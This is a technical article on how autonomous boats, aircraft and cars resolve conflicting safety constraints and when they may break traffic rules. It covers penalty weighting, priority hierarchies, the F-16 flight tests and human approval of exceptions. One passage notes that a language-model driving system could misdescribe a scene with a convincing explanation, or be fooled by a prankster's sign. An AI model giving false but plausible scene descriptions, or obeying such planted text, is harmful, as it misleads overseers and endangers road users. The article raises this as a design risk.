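Let *y* be the boat's shift to starboard in metres. Clearing the barge requires *y* ≥ 60, and staying out of the zone requires *y* ≤ 40. The boat could meet either condition alone, but no value of *y* meets both. Stopping would satisfy both limits, but the boat is 40 metres too close to the barge to stop in time. It could have stopped if it had detected the barge five seconds earlier or had been travelling at 6.9 metres per second.

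Obeying every constraint is easier for a machine without momentum. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) models robots whose speed the controller sets directly, so a command of zero meets every constraint as long as the robot starts within its limits. The boat keeps moving after the engine stops, so it has no such command. Even a robot that could stop instantly might break a constraint if an obstacle were moving towards it.

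Adding limits makes conflicts more likely. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that several safety requirements, combined with the limits of the motors, may leave a filter with a solution in only some of the machine's possible states, and proposes identifying those states beforehand. This is harder at sea. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) reports that its filter for uncrewed boats sometimes has no solution because the boats start too close together, or because wind and current push them closer than the model predicted.

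### When the solver returns nothing

When hard constraints contradict each other, a standard solver returns the status "infeasible" instead of a command. Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026), in *ElastiQP*, warn that this leaves a robot with nothing to execute. The status may also come late. In their benchmark for a humanoid robot, one widely used solver could take more than 93 milliseconds to report that a problem had no solution, while the control loop allowed only 1 millisecond.

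Programmers then have to supply a fallback. If the boat repeats its last valid command, it hits the barge at full speed after 15 seconds. If it brakes, as the ship planner in the previous section would, it hits the barge at 4 metres per second after 20 seconds. Either way it stays out of the keep-out zone. A hard boundary with a simple fallback therefore has the same effect as ranking the boundary above avoiding a collision, even if nobody chose that ranking.

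The usual remedy is to turn hard constraints into soft ones by adding slack variables, which let the controller violate a constraint by some amount in exchange for a penalty. The software for the fleet of boats adds slack only to the constraints that cause the failure and penalizes it heavily, so that a boat gets a best-effort command that quickly restores the distance. But *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that slack guarantees that a command exists, but not that it is safe.

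### Why averaging can be the worst answer

Many controllers penalise the square of each breach. If *w*<sub>c</sub> is the weight on clearance and *w*<sub>b</sub> the weight on the boundary, the boat's controller minimises

*w*<sub>c</sub>(60 − *y*)² + *w*<sub>b</sub>(*y* − 40)²

for shifts between 40 and 60 metres. The solution is a weighted average of the two limits:

*y* = (60*w*<sub>c</sub> + 40*w*<sub>b</sub>) / (*w*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>b</sub>)

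The table compares two choices of weights against strict priority. Under strict priority, the controller satisfies the more important limit as far as possible before it applies the other.

| Method | Shift to starboard | Clearance shortfall | Boundary breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalties, equal weights | 50 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Squared penalties, 99 to 1 for clearance | 59.8 m | 0.2 m | 19.8 m |
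| Strict priority for clearance | 60 m | 0 m | 20 m |
| Strict priority for the boundary | 40 m | 20 m | 0 m |

With equal weights, the controller splits the difference because the penalty is the square of the breach. A single breach of 20 metres adds 400, whereas two breaches of 10 metres add 200 in total. This compromise makes sense only if the harm grows in the same way, and the harm from a collision does not. Suppose the boat touches the barge at any shift below 55 metres, and divers are working everywhere beyond 45 metres. A shift of 50 metres would hit the barge and endanger the divers, whereas 60 metres would avoid the barge and 40 metres would avoid the divers.

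With different numbers, the average would be the best answer. If the boat touches the barge only below 45 metres and the divers are all beyond 55 metres, the 60-metre and 40-metre limits each include a 15-metre buffer. A shift of 50 metres uses part of each buffer and harms nobody. A controller that gave clearance strict priority would send the boat 5 metres into the divers' area to preserve the buffer around the barge.

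A controller that stores only the numbers 60 and 40 cannot distinguish these cases. Designers could store each buffer separately from the danger behind it, with a mild penalty for entering the buffer and a strict limit at its inner edge. They would then have to find out where the danger begins, which is difficult when divers are moving around.

A ratio of 99 to 1 comes close to strict priority. The remaining 0.2 metres is smaller than many position errors, and designers could add it to the required clearance. However, the effective ratio can differ from the chosen one, because planners usually add up the penalties at many points along a path. If the boat would be over the boundary at 33 of those points but too close to the barge at only one, the effective ratio drops to 3 to 1. The boat then shifts 55 metres and falls 5 metres short of the safe clearance.

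Squared penalties also allow small breaches when there is no emergency. Suppose the barge is gone, but the boat's preferred route runs 10 metres beyond the boundary. If the controller gives a weight of 1 to the squared distance from that route and 99 to the squared breach, the boat crosses the line by 10 centimetres. A heavier weight on the breach makes the crossing smaller but never removes it, because a squared penalty is almost zero just past the line.

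### Linear penalties

The result changes if the penalty is proportional to the breach instead of its square. Between 40 and 60 metres, the total penalty is *w*<sub>c</sub>(60 − *y*) + *w*<sub>b</sub>(*y* − 40). This is linear in *y*, so the total is smallest at one end of the range. If clearance has the larger weight, even by 51 to 49, the boat shifts the full 60 metres. On the day without the barge, a linear boundary penalty with a weight of 20 or more keeps the boat from crossing the boundary at all.

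Morton and colleagues built their solver around this property. In their humanoid benchmark, they tightened one constraint until it contradicted the others. Their solver breached one constraint, while two solvers that use squared penalties breached 28 and 29. Morton's solver took 54 microseconds on average when it could start from its previous answer.

They also describe a robot that has backed into a corner as an obstacle approaches, much like the boat's situation. If the walls have the larger weight, the robot stays inside them and collides with the obstacle. If the obstacle has the larger weight, the robot leaves its permitted area. They suggest a default weight of about 1,000 for ordinary control problems, but using the same default for every limit would not resolve the boat's dilemma. With equal linear weights, every shift from 40 to 60 metres incurs the same penalty, so the choice might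 depend on something as trivial as steering effort.

Linear penalties can also fail more abruptly than squared ones. Suppose clearance has a weight of 99 and the boundary a weight of 1. The path past the barge would breach the boundary at 100 points, while the path inside the boundary would come too close to the barge at only one. If the breaches are equal in size, the path inside the boundary has the lower total penalty, so the boat takes it and hits the barge.

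### Strict priority and its price

Strict priority avoids this reversal by solving a series of problems in order of priority. The boat's controller first finds the smallest possible clearance shortfall, which is zero, and keeps only the paths that achieve it, which are the shifts of 60 metres or more. Of these, it keeps those with the smallest boundary breach, which is 20 metres. If several paths remained, it would choose the quickest or smoothest.

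Strict priority differs from switching off the geofence because the controller still searches for the smallest breach. The boat crosses the boundary only as far as it must to avoid the barge, whereas without the geofence it might shift 100 metres if that were convenient.

But strict priority takes more computation. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at the self-driving lorry company Torc Robotics calculate that a car with three levels of rules must solve four problems at every step, and it may take 10 to 100 steps a second. They also prove that a single weighted problem, using squared penalties with finite weights, cannot give exactly the same answer when a higher-ranked rule is stopping the vehicle from doing what it otherwise would. The boat's missing 0.2 metres is an example of this difference.

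Linear penalties can match strict priority, often without large differences between the weights. In nine of 11 types of simulated driving scene, the weights that Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated for safety, law and comfort were nearly equal, in ratios such as 1:1:1 or 2:1:1, whereas engineers had been using 100:10:1. But the right weights change with the situation, and a set that was valid at one moment was typically invalid at the next. The researchers therefore recommend monitoring the result and going back to solving the full series of problems when something looks wrong, but their monitor missed some of the errors.

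Some experimental evidence supports ranking safety limits. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) compared two filters on a simulated robot arm among three obstacles of different importance. The ordinary filter sometimes let the arm touch important obstacles, while the ranked filter always kept it away from the most important one. The setting was simple, and the obstacles' importance was always clear.

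### Rule hierarchies for cars

The car planner that overtook on the shoulder, from *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, ranks each path by the rules it satisfies. If the boat used this method with clearance as the more important rule, its paths would fall into four ranks:

1. Both rules satisfied (impossible here)
2. Only clearance satisfied (a shift of 60 metres or more)
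3. Only the boundary respected (40 metres or less)
4. Neither satisfied (anything in between)

The averaged path of 50 metres therefore comes last.

The number of ranks doubles with each rule, so the six rules for ordinary roads produce 64. To avoid checking every combination, the planner gives each path a score in which satisfying one rule adds more than satisfying all the lower-priority rules together. It compares 7,776 rough paths, picks the one with the highest score and refines it. This takes about a tenth of a second. In one test, the car was moving slowly enough to stop behind the stationary vehicle, so the planner broke the minimum-speed rule and kept the car in its lane.

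The ranks record whether a path breaks a rule, but not by how much. If two paths have the same rank, the planner picks the one with the better average margin across all the rules. Each metre the boat shifts beyond 60 adds a metre of clearance and a metre of boundary breach. If the planner measures both on the same scale, they cancel out, and a shift of 100 metres scores the same as one of 60. A designer who wanted the boat to stay close to the boundary would have to rank paths by the size of the breach too.

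The paper proves that a higher-ranked path always gets a higher score, but this does not guarantee that the car finds the best path. The proof covers a score with abrupt jumps, while the planner uses a smoothed version that is easier to optimise. The refinement may also settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall. The planner relies on knowing the map and the future movements of the other cars, and the tests took place only in simulation.

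*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) makes these hierarchies more flexible. It measures how badly a path breaks each rule and extends the method to uncertain situations. It also allows two rules to have equal rank, which has the same effect as weighting them, so the averaging problem can return when they conflict.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) sorts 25 driving rules into priority levels. The top level includes both the rule against hitting pedestrians and cyclists and a rule against encroaching on a bicycle lane. If a car had to enter an empty bicycle lane to avoid a pedestrian, the levels alone would not determine which rule to break.

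*ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, lets the priority order of whole groups of rules change with the circumstances. A boat using this approach could put clearance ahead of the boundary when the keep-out zone is empty and reverse that order when divers are there, provided its software can tell whether the zone is occupied.

Even a planner that follows its ranking perfectly can do harm if the ranking is wrong, as some of Waymo's construction-zone incidents showed.

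### A simulated aircraft between a fence and another plane

An aeroplane has a harder problem than the boat because it must keep moving to stay in the air. Molnar and colleagues simulated one flying at about 161 metres per second, with another aircraft approaching from the right and two straight geofence boundaries ahead. The barrier function for the other aircraft was the distance to it minus 30 metres, and the function for each boundary was the distance to it minus 15 metres. They combined these three functions into one that roughly equals the smallest of them.

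The aircraft accelerated, pitched up and turned left to avoid the other plane, then turned right and flew along the geofence. All three margins stayed positive. An earlier version of the filter had failed a test with only a geofence. Its barrier function did not include the roll angle, so the filter could not make the aircraft turn. Instead, it slowed the aircraft to a halt in front of the boundary, which satisfied the equations but is impossible for a real aeroplane.

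The guarantee holds only if the aircraft starts within its limits and the filter has the other plane's position and velocity. The limits must also be compatible, so that some command always satisfies all of them. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that the general conditions for this are still an open problem. The guarantee also assumes no limits on how hard the aircraft can accelerate or roll. The researchers tuned the filter to keep its commands reasonable, but they warn that adding such limits and relaxing the safety constraint to accommodate them would void the guarantee. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) later accounted for command limits for a simulated aircraft near a geofence.

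The simulated aircraft had enough room to avoid both the other plane and the geofence, so the test does not show what the filter would do if it could not avoid both. The boat example suggests a problem with the merged function. The boat's two margins are *y* − 60 and 40 − *y*, and the smaller margin is greatest at 50 metres, where both are −10. A filter that tried to make the smallest margin as large as possible would therefore steer the boat to 50 metres, as squared penalties with equal weights would.

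### The F-16 flight tests

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. A pilot on board deliberately tried to break the limits.

Guardrails does not solve an optimisation problem in flight. That may help with certification, because aerospace requirements often prohibit such solvers in the control loop, according to *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025). Instead, it relies on a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began that turn immediately, and takes *h* from the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. It then blends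 the pilot's command with the backup command:

*u* = (1 − *λ*)*u*<sub>pilot</sub> + *λu*<sub>backup</sub>

Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As *h* falls to zero, *λ* rises to 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over.

For the boat, the backup manoeuvre could be full braking. If the barge had been detected in time, Guardrails would have started to slow the boat before the distance fell to 160 metres. The method prevents conflicts by always keeping an escape route open, but it cannot do this if a barge appears too late for the boat to brake.

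The tests began with single limits and then combined them. One limited the forces on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g, another set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and a third used a geofence. The pilot flew straight at the geofence, and Guardrails turned the jet parallel to it. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the boundary, and Guardrails counteracted the commands. The longest combined test, with a geofence, an altitude floor and g-limits, lasted 10 minutes.

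The jet never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits. The force on the pilot sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the jet's controls responded in a more complicated way than the model predicted. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 scenarios as successes, and suggest fixing the excess with an extra margin or a better model.

The mathematical guarantee applies only to a model of the jet, which treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose always points in the direction of flight. The guarantee also requires the aircraft to start in a state from which the backup turn is safe. The small excesses show that these simplifications matter in practice, though the geofence and altitude results suggest that the method can tolerate them.

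In one combined test, the geofence and the 4 g limit nearly conflicted. The jet banked to 75 degrees to stay inside the geofence, and a level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g. If Guardrails had begun the turn much later, staying inside would have required more than 4 g. Guardrails caps the g-command directly, so the jet would probably have crossed the geofence.

The tests did not include a case where the jet had to cross the geofence to avoid a collision. Singletary and colleagues list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work, which would require an evasive backup manoeuvre and a safety function that includes the distance to the other plane. The level turn could satisfy the geofence, altitude and g-limits together, but it would not help if another aircraft were in its path. Adding that aircraft to the safety function would allow Guardrails to detect the conflict, but the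 designers would still have to decide whether the jet should cross the geofence to avoid a collision.

The VISTA also had a pilot, who ended one of the combined tests by taking over. An uncrewed aircraft would need a working radio link and a remote pilot who understood the conflict in time.

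## How can a machine tell when a spatial rule may be broken?

A ranking of rules helps a machine only if it can recognise which situation it is in. Suppose a lorry has stopped in a two-lane street with a solid line down the middle. To drive round it as a careful driver would, an automated car must establish that the lorry has broken down, that the other lane is clear, and that the law or local custom allows it to cross the line.

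Programmers can write the exception as a logical rule, train the car on simulated examples, or ask a language model to judge the scene. Written exceptions are easiest to check, but they fail in cases nobody foresaw. Learned exceptions have mostly worked in one narrow simulation, and there is even less evidence for language models on roads. All three methods fail if the car misreads the scene.

### A rule and the exception that defeats it

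In ordinary logic, "never cross a solid line" contradicts "you may cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle". Defeasible logic avoids the contradiction by treating a rule as a default that a stronger rule can defeat. For the lorry, a programmer could write:

1. solid line ⇒ crossing forbidden
2. solid line ∧ vehicle ahead has broken down ∧ opposite lane clear ⇒ crossing permitted
3. rule 2 outranks rule 1

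Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "normally implies". The third line lets the car cross but does not require it to. Without that line, the two rules would cancel out and the software would reach no conclusion about crossing. If an oncoming car appears, rule 2 no longer applies and the ban applies again. The programmer can also add a "defeater", which blocks a conclusion without proving the opposite. For example, a defeater for vehicles waiting at a red light would block the permission to cross and leave the ban in force.

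Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues applied this logic to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022, *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*). One rule forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. The researchers encoded the ban as the base rule and the two conditions as an exception that takes priority over it.

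They then compared their software's verdicts on 40 overtaking manoeuvres with the judgements of ordinary drivers and experts. In the 16 clear cases, people agreed with the software about legality 84% of the time on average. In the 24 borderline cases, agreement fell to 59%. Bhuiyan and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. It also shows a weakness of the method, because software needs a numerical threshold for "safely" and people often disagree with its verdict near that threshold.

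The rule must also define "clear" as a distance. Suppose the car must drive 30 metres in the opposite lane to pass the lorry, at 5 metres per second. That takes six seconds, during which an oncoming car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 83 metres. The lane must therefore be clear for at least 113 metres, plus a margin. If the lorry blocks the car's view of that stretch, the car may have to edge over the line before it can tell whether crossing is allowed.

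### Checking a path against the law

The survey that introduced the Manas and Paschke framework illustrated it with a solid line, but the framework's own worked example is a stop line. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, start from the German rule that a car at a red light must stop before the line. They add an exception for a car with an emergency vehicle behind it. In simplified form, the path must satisfy this formula at every moment:

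red light ⇒ (stopped before the line) ∨ (emergency vehicle behind ∧ car crosses the line)

The symbol ∨ means "or". The software checks a recorded or planned path against the formula, second by second, and shows where the path fails, but it does not steer the car. Manas and Paschke tested the software on simulated traffic scenes, some of which they altered by hand because public datasets contain few emergencies.

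The formula permits a car to cross the line for an ambulance, although Manas and Paschke wanted to require it. A car that stays at the line in front of the ambulance satisfies the part before the "or", so the formula would accept as lawful what they class as a violation.

The formula's result depends on how its terms are defined as well as on its structure. An object counts as "in front" if it is in the same lane and no more than 1 metre away. If "behind" uses the same distance, an ambulance waiting 2 metres back does not trigger the exception. For brevity, the published formula also leaves out whether the ambulance is using its lights or siren, so an ambulance returning empty to its station would trigger the exception.

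Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average. That would be too slow for a swerve, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 37 metres in that time, but it would not matter to a car standing behind a lorry. Manas and Paschke suggest running the check only when something relevant is present, such as an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian. They also assume that the car has detected the exceptional situation correctly, but acknowledge that it may not have.

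### Crossing after a wait

The rule that Morignot and Nashashibi wrote for their CyCab, the small automated vehicle stuck behind a furniture lorry, comes closest to what a human driver does. In plain form it is:

car has stopped behind another vehicle ∧ car has waited long enough ∧ solid line beside the lane ∧ opposite lane clear ⇒ car moves into the opposite lane

The software records the end of the wait by changing the car's "driver emotion" from "Relaxed" to "Nervous". Morignot and Nashashibi do not say how long the wait should be, which they consider a question for psychologists. They based the rules on the experience of colleagues with driving licences, because they found no existing model of when drivers relax traffic law.

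The rule has no condition about why the vehicle ahead has stopped. The table applies it to four scenes.

| Scene | What the car does after the wait | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry has broken down; opposite lane empty | Crosses the line | Justified exception |
| Lorry is last in a queue at a level crossing; opposite lane empty | Crosses the line | Unjustified exception |
| Fallen tree blocks the lane | Stays, because the rule requires a vehicle ahead | Missed exception |
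| Lorry has broken down; software does not count an oncoming cyclist as a vehicle | Crosses the line | Possible collision |

A programmer could correct each of these errors by adding a condition, but would first have to anticipate the situation in which it occurs. A second version of the rule, which lets the car drive along the pavement, has a worse omission. As published, it does not require the pavement to be clear, so the car could drive at people walking there.

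The model also stores every fact as true or false. If sensor data indicates an 80% probability that the lane is clear, the software must still record it as either clear or not clear, so the rule can't take the uncertainty into account. Morignot and Nashashibi suggest adding a probabilistic model to deal with this.

*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) applies defaults and exceptions to driving in general. Its system had 35 rules, and the paper argues that people do not need many more to drive. One rule tells the car to move left around an obstacle that is not a motor vehicle, provided the left lane is clear. This would deal with the fallen tree, but the broken-down lorry is a motor vehicle and would need a different rule. The system can produce a proof of each decision, so an engineer can see which rule caused a mistake.

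Kothawade and colleagues write that, in theory, their system will never make a wrong decision as long as its rules and its description of the scene are correct. Neither condition is safe to assume on a real road. The description can be wrong, and they give the example of a strip of tape that makes image software read a 35 mph sign as 85. The rules can also be incomplete. Westhofen and colleagues examined a German rule on following distance that applies "generally" and concluded that nobody can list all the exceptions implied by that word, so some cases need individual judgement.

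### Learning when to cross

A car can also learn an exception through reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) used this method to teach a simulated car to cross a solid line when an object blocked its lane. They built 1,000 such scenarios, each with an 80-metre route, and used 800 for training.

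The car lost points for breaking any of three rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. As the car approached the obstacle, the software cut the penalties for leaving the lane or the road to a tenth but left the collision penalty unchanged. The car earned 60 points for reaching the end of the route in its own lane, and 10 for reaching it out of position.

The training began with ordinary driving and added blocked lanes after 3,000 of the 40,000 steps. The researchers compared several versions of the software:

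- Versions that controlled steering and acceleration directly did not master the task, and reducing the penalties made no clear difference to them.
- A version that chose a short path for a separate controller to follow did much better.
- The same version did better still with the reduced penalties.

The best version usually got around the obstacle and back into its lane. In most of its failures, it returned to the lane too early.

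Such a system could learn to cross too readily under this reward. Bogdoll and colleagues do not give the scaling factor for the lane penalty, but if it were 1, a car driving 20 metres outside the lane would lose 20 points normally and 2 points near an obstacle. Finishing earns 60 points, which a car that waited behind the obstacle would never receive, so crossing would score much higher than waiting even at the full penalty.

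This is reasonable if every obstacle is permanent. But training a car only on such scenes doesn't teach it that a lorry in a queue will soon move. Designers could add scenes in which waiting is rewarded more than crossing, though they would again have to anticipate them. The paper also doesn't mention oncoming traffic, the main danger of crossing the line on a real road.

The simulator also made perception easy. It gave the training software exact information about when the lane was blocked, and it gave the car a small overhead picture of the road that included the obstacle and the planned route. A real car would have to build that picture from its own sensors, with the lorry hiding part of the road. The study therefore shows that a car can learn the manoeuvre, but is weak evidence that it can learn when the manoeuvre is justified.

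Mistakes are also harder to fix in a learned system. An engineer who finds that a written rule ignores queues can add a condition, but with a learned system the engineer has to add examples, retrain it and check that it has not become worse at something else.

### Asking a language model

A language model might handle the fallen tree without a special rule, because it has learned from text that a fallen tree will not move by itself. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes two ways to use such models in a car. A system by Cai and colleagues retrieves the traffic laws that seem relevant, then uses a language model to interpret them, advise the planner and explain the advice. Han and colleagues use image and language processing to recognise the rules that apply at a location, then remove illegal manoeuvres from the planner's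 options.

The survey calls the first system experimental and gives no accuracy figures for either. Even the 40 harbour scenes used for the vision-language boat system described earlier provide more numerical evidence.

Han's system would probably leave the car behind the lorry. It disables lane changes for overtaking when it detects a no-passing zone, and it provides no exception.

With Cai's system, the result would depend on which laws the software retrieved. Crossing the line to pass a stationary vehicle is lawful in Britain but, according to Morignot and Nashashibi, breaks the rules in France. A car in Britain would wait unnecessarily if the software found the ban but not the exception, and a car in France would break the law if the software applied the British exception there. According to the survey, language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions.

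A false description of the scene can be more dangerous than bad legal reasoning, because the explanation may still sound convincing. For example, the model might report that a lorry has broken down with its hazard lights flashing and that the opposite lane is clear, when the lorry is actually indicating left to turn and the model has overlooked a motorcycle. The argument for crossing would be sound if the description were true, so someone who read only the explanation might approve. A prankster could also mislead the model by holding up a sign with the words "Broken down, please pass".

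Designers could reduce this risk by having the model estimate only whether the lorry has broken down, while radar checks for oncoming traffic and a written rule determines whether the car may cross. The survey describes a similar compromise for legal texts, in which lawyers write rules in restricted English and software converts them into logic by a fixed procedure. Narrowing the model's task would prevent it from inventing an exception, but would also give up some of the flexibility that made it attractive.

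### What the British Law Commissions asked

Whichever method a developer uses, someone has to decide which exceptions are acceptable. In their review of the law on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether such vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or "edge through" pedestrians. Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate* quotes the commissions as calling these "sample questions" about the broader issue of when a vehicle should depart from the rules.

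The Scottish Law Commission published the analysis of the answers in 2019. Of the 124 respondents who discussed the pavement, 70 (56%) expressly supported mounting it to let an emergency vehicle pass, and 64 (52%) expressly supported mounting it to avoid a collision. Only 46 (37%) supported it to keep traffic moving. The respondents, who included many companies and campaign groups, were not a representative sample of the public.

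Supporters mostly wanted automated vehicles to have the same options as human drivers, while opponents doubted that a car could use those options safely. Transport Systems Catapult, a technology centre, argued that swerving onto the pavement would very rarely be the best choice where the limit is 30 mph. The car's sensors might not cover the pavement well enough, people could step out of buildings, and the kerb could make the car hard to control.

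These objections are much weaker for a car that creeps onto an empty pavement to let an ambulance through. A bus and coach operators' association suggested a maximum of about 5 kilometres per hour, and the road safety charity Brake, which opposed all sudden manoeuvres onto the pavement, accepted slow ones for emergency vehicles if developers could demonstrate that they were safe. Their position would be easy to write as an exception:

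emergency vehicle behind ∧ pavement empty ∧ speed at most 5 km/h ⇒ car may mount the pavement

The hard part is establishing that the pavement is empty. Volvo proposed that pavements should be outside a car's operational design domain if the car cannot deal with the conflicts that may arise there. A car with poor sensors would then have a stricter limit than a car with good ones. Unlike those who wanted parity with human drivers, the Metropolitan Police wanted the vehicle always to obey the law and leave any deviation to the person in charge of it.

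Opinions on speeding split almost evenly among 123 respondents. In a separate poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 85% said they would let an automated vehicle slightly exceed the limit for safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision. The idea was to stay within the tolerance in police guidance of 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

A car has 36% more kinetic energy at 35 mph than at 30. Transport Systems Catapult predicted that manufacturers would compete to use any tolerance above the speed limit, which would make it the new limit. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety opposed even speeding to escape danger, because the software should avoid situations that require it. That aim is sensible, but a car cannot prevent every emergency that other drivers cause.

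The question about pedestrians drew the strongest reaction. About 60 of 125 respondents firmly opposed edging through a crowd, and about 30 argued for it, mostly with safeguards. Charles Fox, a researcher who studies such encounters with game theory, argued that if people know a vehicle will always stop, they will take priority every time and it will never get through. Morignot and Nashashibi describe similar behaviour during a 2011 trial in La Rochelle, where children amused themselves by stepping in front of an automated bus whenever it started to move. But Fox's solution requires a small probability that the vehicle will hurt someone, which is much harder to justify than crossing an empty lane.

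The Commissions concluded that a digital highway code could not set a precise rule for every situation. They suggested a forum where developers and regulators would discuss how to interpret existing rules and explain to the public when a vehicle might cross a white line or mount the pavement. They modelled it on a working group in Singapore. A 2019 technical reference there ranks safety above traffic flow and discusses crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car.

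After two more consultations, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022) published their final recommendations for automated vehicle legislation. Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so perfect obedience is not required. The government must also issue safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

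The Act does not list the situations in which a vehicle may break a spatial rule. In Britain, the ordinary rules already let a driver pass the broken-down lorry, so the omission matters little in that case. But the developer still has to decide whether a car may use an empty pavement to let an ambulance pass.

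## Who should authorise an exception, and can they answer in time?

A developer that lets a car use an empty pavement to make way for an ambulance must decide who authorises each exception. The car could decide alone, or it could need approval from a remote assistant, an emergency official or someone on board. The choice depends largely on how long approval takes. A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds. A person at a distance can therefore approve a detour or a rescue, but only the car can decide in time to swerve.

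Human approval has also failed when there was enough time for it. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped in the road while waiting for answers. In Austin, a remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, but there is little evidence so far on how well this works.

### How far a car travels before someone answers

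The table shows how far a car moving at 13.4 metres per second travels during each delay. The first two delays are medians from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The third is an assumed five seconds for a full reply, which Waymo says takes "a matter of seconds".

| Delay | What happens in that time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 seconds | A signal travels one way between the car and an assistant in the United States | 2 m |
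| 0.25 seconds | A signal travels one way between the car and an assistant abroad | 3.4 m |
| 5 seconds | An assistant reads a question and replies | 67 m |
| 30 seconds | A company answers an emergency official's call, at the Californian limit | 402 m |
| 2 minutes | A company directs its fleet away from an emergency, at the Californian limit | 1,608 m |

Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car, which will reach the child in 1.9 seconds. Sending a question to a remote assistant and getting the reply would take 0.3 seconds. That would leave 1.6 seconds for an assistant who had not been watching the car to understand the scene and choose a path, and for the car to steer. Waymo's assistants do not watch cars until they receive a request, and the company does not design those requests for avoiding collisions.

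A collision in Santa Monica shows how a car and a remote assistant divide the work. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

A rescue often leaves more time. In the earlier example, the direct route through the divers' area saved the patrol boat four minutes. If the boat waited 30 seconds for permission, it would still save three and a half. The person who answered might also know whether anyone was diving that day.

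### What a remote assistant may approve

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's new rules for testing driverless cars, distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers, who brake, steer or accelerate in real time.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance staff, and he published their replies. Aurora's assistants can only advise its driverless lorries (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody responds, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Tesla allows the most remote driving. As a last resort, its staff may take control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but when it replied it had used the tool only in training.

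May Mobility's assistants come closest to authorising exceptions, because they can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes but that falls outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The software then checks the manoeuvre again and may delay, adjust or reject it.

Motional's *Smart Choices* (2023) explains that the company's car stops and contacts an agent if the only way forward breaks a traffic rule, such as a ban on crossing a lane divider. But the car rejects any suggestion that breaks driving rules, such as mounting a kerb. An agent could help a Motional car behind the broken-down lorry choose among lawful paths, but if there were none, the car would have to wait.

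Motional reported in its letter to Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how often the cars asked for help.

All seven companies told Markey that the car's software makes the final decision on whether to follow an assistant's advice. This protects a cyclist who appears after the assistant has drawn a path, but the assistant may also be unable to correct the software's mistakes. If the software mistook steam from a manhole for a solid object, it could keep rejecting a path that the assistant could see was clear.

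### Germany's technical supervisor

German law sets out a procedure for the case that Motional's description leaves unclear. In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas under a "technical supervisor". This person can switch off the automated driving function and authorise certain manoeuvres, but does not have to watch the vehicle constantly.

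Sections 1e and 1f of the Act would apply to the lorry in roughly this way:

1. The car determines that it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, and enters a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres, such as crossing the solid line, and sends the supervisor data about the scene.
3. The supervisor releases a manoeuvre if the data is good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
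4. The car carries it out.

If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it and stay in or return to a minimal risk condition.

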